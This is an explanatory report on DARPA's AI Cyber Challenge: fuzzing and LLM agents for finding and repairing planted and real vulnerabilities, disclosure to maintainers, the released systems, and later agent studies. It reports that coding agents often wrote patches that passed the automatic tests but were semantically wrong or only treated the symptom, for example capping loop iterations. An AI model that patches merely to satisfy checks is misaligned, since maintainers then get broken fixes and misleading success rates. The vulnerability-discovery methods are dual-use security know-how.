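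The discovery test used a parallel fuzzer taken from Atlantis, with 16 processor cores for each harness that could reach a planted flaw. The fuzzer ran three times, for up to six hours each time, and a flaw counted as found if any run triggered it. It found 34 of the 63 flaws: 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java. Java programs often require highly structured input, such as valid XML, which random changes tend to break. Many of the Java flaws also made the program hang or run out of memory, and fuzzers handle such failures badly.

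For repair, they used two agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Code is Anthropic's general-purpose coding tool, and MultiRetrieval is one of the simpler patching agents in Atlantis. For every flaw, each agent received a working PoV and the sanitizer's report, and was run three times. Claude Code fixed 33 flaws and MultiRetrieval fixed 31. Together they fixed 36 different flaws, for a total of about $340 in LLM fees.

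These conditions were much easier than those in the competition. The fuzzer ran only on harnesses that led to a flaw, whereas a CRS had to divide its effort among as many as 55. The agents didn't have to find anything first. Neither the fuzzer nor the agents had to sort crashes or run unattended for six days. The results measure the difficulty of the flaws and can't be ranked against those of the seven finalists.

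Zhang and colleagues nevertheless argue that a CRS that applied these basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. Nobody has built one to test this, but the claim is plausible, since Theori came third with 34 accurate PoVs and 20 accurate patches.

The competing systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer had missed, eight in C and 14 in Java. LLMs were probably the main reason, since FuzzingBrain found several of these flaws using only LLMs and ordinary parallel fuzzing. Some of the flaws could be reached only by input that was compressed or encoded in a particular way. A fuzzer is very unlikely to produce such an input by chance, but an LLM can read the code and write a script that produces it. Fifteen of the 22 were in delta scans, where the LLM could focus on the code that had changed.

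The 22 also imply that the systems found 32 of the 34 flaws the fuzzer could reach, and that no system found seven of the flaws. Two of the hardest flaws were in curl, a tool for transferring data. One required an input encrypted with AES and then encoded as text, and LLMs kept getting such calculations wrong without tools.

Individual systems often missed flaws that the fuzzer found, usually for practical reasons. One flaw in systemd, a component of most Linux systems, crashed the program only on the second run, so a CRS that tested each input just once discarded a valid PoV. Another, in the video decoder dav1d, showed up only with a sanitizer that most teams didn't use properly, and only Buttercup caught it.

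Similarly, in repair, the competing systems fixed 16 flaws that neither simple agent could fix, while the agents between them fixed nine that no competing system had. One of the nine was in Wireshark. Atlantis contained the agent that later fixed it, but during the competition Atlantis allowed 30 minutes for each flaw, and building Wireshark took up most of that time.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

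The counts of 33 fixes for Claude Code and 31 for MultiRetrieval depended on people reading the patches. Claude Code's patches compiled, stopped the PoV and passed the functional tests for 53 of the 63 flaws, and MultiRetrieval's did so for 57. Two reviewers, working independently, then rejected Claude Code's patches for 20 of those flaws and MultiRetrieval's for 26 as semantically incorrect. With automatic checks alone, the agents would have appeared to fix 84% and 90% of the flaws, instead of about half.

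One example comes from Commons Compress, a Java library that unpacks archives. An archive can contain a symbolic link, which is a small file that points to another file. The planted flaw let a malicious link point outside the folder where the user was unpacking the archive. A correct patch checks where the link leads and leaves it alone if it is harmless. The incorrect patch rewrote relative links ("the file next to this one") as absolute ones (a full path on this computer). This blocked the attack, and no test detected the change. But if the user later moved the unpacked folder, its links would still point to the old location.

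Other patches treated the symptom. For instance, when a planted flaw made a program loop forever, the agents often limited the number of repetitions instead of correcting the condition that should have ended the loop.

The accuracy of the competing teams' patches varied widely:

| Team | Accurate patches | Patches counted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shellphish | 11 | 11 | 100% |
| Team Atlanta | 31 | 37 | 83.8% |
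| Trail of Bits | 19 | 24 | 79.2% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 3 | 4 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 3 | 33.3% |
| Theori | 20 | 63 | 31.7% |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | 14 | 60 | 23.3% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from these figures that most of the competing systems made fewer semantic errors than the two simple agents. The comparison is shaky because the contest's rules also counted redundant patches as inaccurate, even if they were good repairs, and left out patches that failed the functional tests. Theori's 31.7% therefore doesn't mean that two-thirds of its patches would have harmed the software.

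Shellphish's caution gave it a perfect record but limited its number of patches. Its CRS waited at least an hour before submitting a patch and fuzzed the repaired program for five minutes to see whether it still crashed. It ended up with 11 patches, about a third as many as Team Atlanta, which checked its patches against several PoVs and accepted a few mistakes. Team Atlanta's strategy was clearly better under the scoring rules, though a maintainer who has to read every patch might prefer Shellphish's.

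## August 2025 to December 2026: real bugs, released code and attempts at reuse

The systems in the final also found real-world vulnerabilities. DARPA announced 18 of them on August 8, 2025, six in C and 12 in Java. Every team had found at least one, and maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the six in C. The systems wrote 11 patches for these flaws, all for Java, according to CyberScoop. Carney's slides show that the systems wrote three of the patches without a PoV. The lack of C patches is odd, because the same systems repaired many planted flaws in C.

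Later counts are higher than DARPA's 18. Zhang and colleagues count 25 real-world vulnerabilities in 10 projects, 12 of them patched. Woeste, of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), gives 27 candidates. Neither explains the difference. DARPA announced its figure about five weeks after the round ended, so people probably identified more bugs as they worked through the remaining crashes. The 27 include one that OSS-Fuzz had already found, which Zhang and colleagues may not have counted as new.

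Based on the count of 25 real-world vulnerabilities found, the systems patched 48% of them, compared with 80% of the planted ones. Planted flaws have a definite cause and a known repair, which may have made them easier to fix.

### Reporting the bugs to maintainers

OpenSSF brought in OSTIF to handle the real bugs, and OSTIF chose the security firm Ada Logics to check them. Ada Logics reproduced all 27, with help from Kudu Dynamics and the seven teams. According to Zhang and colleagues, the coordinators contacted each project privately, shared the PoV and repair advice, and kept the details secret until the project released a fix or 90 days had passed. In several cases they also sent a patch written by a CRS.

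Some of the reproduced bugs were still of no use to the maintainers. Apache POI's threat model warns users to expect any type of exception when they process documents, so the project does not treat an exception as a security flaw. Another project already knew about its bug from OSS-Fuzz but had not fixed it. Other projects had changed the faulty code before Ada Logics got to it. Woeste thinks this happened because the teams had already given their fuzzing harnesses to those projects, and the harnesses then found the same bugs.

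Woeste names six affected projects, including curl and healthcare-data-harmonization, but does not say how many fixes maintainers accepted in total. Zhang and colleagues' count of 12 patches therefore measures what the systems produced, and the number that reached users is unknown. Woeste suggests that a CRS should read a project's documentation before reporting anything, to learn what the project considers a security bug.

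### The code came out quickly and the data did not

Four of the seven teams released their systems on the day of the results. Carney's slides scheduled the release of FuzzingBrain for August 10 and of BugBuster and Lacrosse for August 24, so the first four were presumably Atlantis, Buttercup, RoboDuck and Artiphishell. DARPA confirmed on its podcast that all seven are now public. Each team had agreed to use a license approved by the Open Source Initiative, as DARPA had specified. The official AI Cyber Challenge archive links to the finalists' code from both rounds, the contest's programming interface and SHERPA, a tool for writing fuzzing harnesses.

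In August 2025, DARPA promised to publish the competition's challenges, telemetry and other data within weeks. Carney's slides gave October, depending on how disclosure of the real bugs went. A year later, in the conference version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues still listed the data as awaiting DARPA's official release. Until DARPA releases the data, outsiders cannot fully check the retrospective's results on individual flaws.

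### Why the released systems were hard to run

Seven months after the final, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) described all seven systems as largely unusable outside their original teams. The researchers work at Georgia Tech and Microsoft and include Taesoo Kim, so they had inside knowledge of Atlantis, but they were also presenting their own solution to the problem.

Their main complaint was that the teams had built everything for the contest's cloud environment, which the organizers shut down afterwards. Atlantis needs more than 20 virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud and 42 tebibytes of storage, and it requests more machines from Azure as it runs. Anyone using it on a new project would first have to rebuild that setup.

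The teams had also duplicated a lot of work. Each had written its own code to track LLM spending, rebuild patched software and rerun PoVs, although five used the same open-source program, LiteLLM, to route requests to models. Each team now has to update its own version whenever an LLM supplier or cloud service changes something.

Finally, the parts of a CRS were hard to separate. A researcher who wanted to combine Atlantis's fuzzers with Buttercup's patcher would have to rewrite one inside the other. This makes it hard to find out which techniques work best, because the contest scored only complete systems.

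"Largely unusable" is too strong for some of the seven systems, though it fits Atlantis, BugBuster and Lacrosse much better. Chin and colleagues themselves list standalone versions of Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain, and a guide to running Artiphishell locally. Trail of Bits announced a version of Buttercup for laptops the day after the results. A laptop has much less computing power than the cloud resources available in the final, so Buttercup's score there is weak evidence of how well the laptop version works.

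### OSS-CRS

Chin and colleagues responded with OSS-CRS, a platform for running CRSs on an ordinary machine. The user writes one configuration file that lists the systems to run and gives each a set of processor cores, a memory limit and an LLM budget in dollars. One command then builds the CRS's tools, another compiles the software under test, and a third starts the search.

All LLM requests go through a single gateway, which refuses them once the budget runs out. The systems exchange inputs, PoVs and patches through a shared folder, so one CRS can find a crash and another can repair it. If one CRS fails, the others keep running. To test patches faster, the platform restores a saved copy of the compiled program and recompiles only what the patch affects. OSS-CRS uses the OSS-Fuzz build format, so in principle it works on more than 1,000 projects.

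The researchers moved Atlantis's three bug-finding systems to the platform. Atlantis-Java took about one person-day, Atlantis-Multilang about three and Atlantis-C more than four. Most of the work was replacing connections to the contest's servers and changing how the software was built. The main fuzzers and LLM agents stayed almost the same. The researchers also added a new component, based on Claude Code, for repairs.

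They then ran Atlantis for up to 24 hours on each of eight OSS-Fuzz projects, using half of a 32-core machine and an LLM budget of $50 per run. It found 10 previously unknown bugs, including three of high severity. When the paper appeared in March 2026, maintainers had fixed three bugs, confirmed one, and not responded about the other six.

The test shows that Atlantis's methods can work without the cloud, but it doesn't measure how much they add to ordinary fuzzing. Chin and colleagues report no plain fuzzing run on the same eight projects, and some of those projects were new to OSS-Fuzz and may still have had bugs that were easy to find. They also had not yet ported another finalist's system or measured whether several systems do better together.

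By May 2026, Team Atlanta had used OSS-CRS to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including PHP and the boot loader U-Boot, according to Woeste. Maintainers had fixed nine and confirmed another eight. OpenSSF now hosts both OSS-CRS and FuzzingBrain.

### What happened to the $1.4 million

The extra prizes announced at the final were also meant to cover work on hospital systems, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. In practice, the money funded a bug bounty. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported in 2026 that DARPA reviewed the teams' proposals to examine important open-source packages and tracked how the teams dealt with the maintainers. Each team could earn up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 in total.

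When the bounty ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and the data store Redis. The government had awarded $830,000 of the $1.4 million. That is exactly $10,000 per vulnerability, so the limit may have applied to each vulnerability rather than each project.

Cybersecurity Dive does not break the awards down by team. *Working With DARPA to Secure Open Source Infrastructure* (Leano, 2026) describes a find by Theori, one of the participants. Theori's system scanned more than 600,000 lines of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in under six hours and listed 411 possible vulnerabilities. The team checked the 17 most severe and produced working PoVs for 14. To avoid overloading the maintainers, it reported only one, a memory flaw that might let an attacker run code. On Leano's figures, this left 13 reproduced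 flaws unreported.

None of the projects that Cybersecurity Dive names in connection with the bounty is hospital software, although hospitals do run Linux. The clearest health care work is a partnership between Trail of Bits and the US Department of Health and Human Services to find flaws in medical devices. The article treats this as separate from the prizes. Michael Brown, who led the Buttercup team, said the partnership had fixed many vulnerabilities. Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system for device firmware because it usually comes as compiled binaries.

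Progress has been slow elsewhere in critical infrastructure. Theori's Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" operators. Some organizations did not understand how the technology would work on their systems, some thought their own security staff were enough, and others were interested but could not get permission.

### The teams' later work

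The teams have found many more bugs in open-source software since the final. The FuzzingBrain team's website lists 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects as of February 2026, with 43 confirmed and 36 fixed. The team used LLMs to write new harnesses and then fuzzed each target, typically for 20 hours or more. Two of the six entries for the printing system CUPS seem to be mistakes in fuzzing harnesses, which would not affect CUPS users, so the total is probably slightly too high.

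Woeste credits 42-b3yond-6ug with 12 vulnerabilities in and around the Linux kernel and 10 in other programs. These totals can't be added to the bounty's 83, since some bugs probably appear in both.

Theori now sells its technology under the name Xint. On September 29, 2026, Xint announced that DARPA had selected it to study the security of messaging applications used across the Department of War. The press release, *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (Business Wire, 2026), identifies Theori as Xint's parent company and describes Xint as the AIxCC competitor, though the company entered as Theori.

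For its application, Xint scanned the Android version of the encrypted messenger Signal for an hour and found three bugs that crashed it. Signal's maintainers fixed them in version 8.11. Xint did not claim that the bugs exposed anyone's messages. The announcement does not name the DARPA program or give the value of the award. DARPA's *SBIR* describes a small-business program that closely resembles this work. The program looks for flaws in the code around a messenger's encryption.

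### How maintainers received AI-written reports

While the finalists were looking for bugs, many maintainers were already receiving more AI-written reports than they could handle. In January 2026, curl ended its bug bounty after unconfirmed AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers, according to Chin and colleagues. The maintainers of the video software FFmpeg complained about Google sending them reports of valid bugs without patches. They called these reports "CVE slop", after CVE, the standard catalog of known vulnerabilities.

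A CRS should in principle help with both problems, because it can supply a PoV and a patch with each report. Experience since the final partly supports this. The FuzzingBrain team reports a false positive rate below 5% and found that clear reports with a small PoV and a proposed patch got bugs fixed fastest. Maintainers of CUPS and Apache Avro, a data format library, fixed bugs within days, but by February 2026 the maintainers of the Bluetooth software BlueZ had fixed none of its five.

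Curl's maintainers were open to some AI-assisted research. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer, was curious about AIxCC and examined how its organizers had planted flaws in curl, as he explained in daniel.haxx.se's *AIxCC curl details* (2025). Curl also fixed an authentication flaw that FuzzingBrain reported. In June 2026, curl was among the first 19 projects in an initiative that Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes. Trail of Bits' staff check which AI findings are real, which the maintainers would otherwise have to do, and work with them on repairs, so people still do much of the work that AIxCC set out to automate.

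### The same flaws with newer models

General-purpose models have also become much better at finding vulnerabilities since the final. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release publicly, AIxCC finalists told Cybersecurity Dive that their own tools were far cheaper. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits said that a company might spend $50,000 or more on Claude and get only uninformative bugs. The finalists have a stake in this comparison, and the article cites no test of their tools and Claude on the same code.

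The evidence on repair is better. In *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), Team Atlanta's Georgia Tech members repeated Zhang and colleagues' repair test on the planted flaws with 10 combinations of coding agent and model, all current in February 2026. The best combination correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws and the weakest about 36, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the original test. The newer agents had only one run at each flaw instead of three, so these figures may understate the improvement.

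The best of these off-the-shelf agents fixed about as many planted flaws as the seven finalists' combined total of 43. The finalists had the harder job, but the result suggests that a team building a CRS in 2026 would gain less from designing its own patching agents than Team Atlanta did in 2025. The choice of model mattered more than the agent software.

Even with the best combination, about a fifth of the patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong. The researchers tried to reduce this share by having another agent choose among patches from several agents, without telling it which were correct. Its choices generally matched or beat the best single agent's patches. Three candidates were usually enough, and adding more raised the cost without reliably improving the result.
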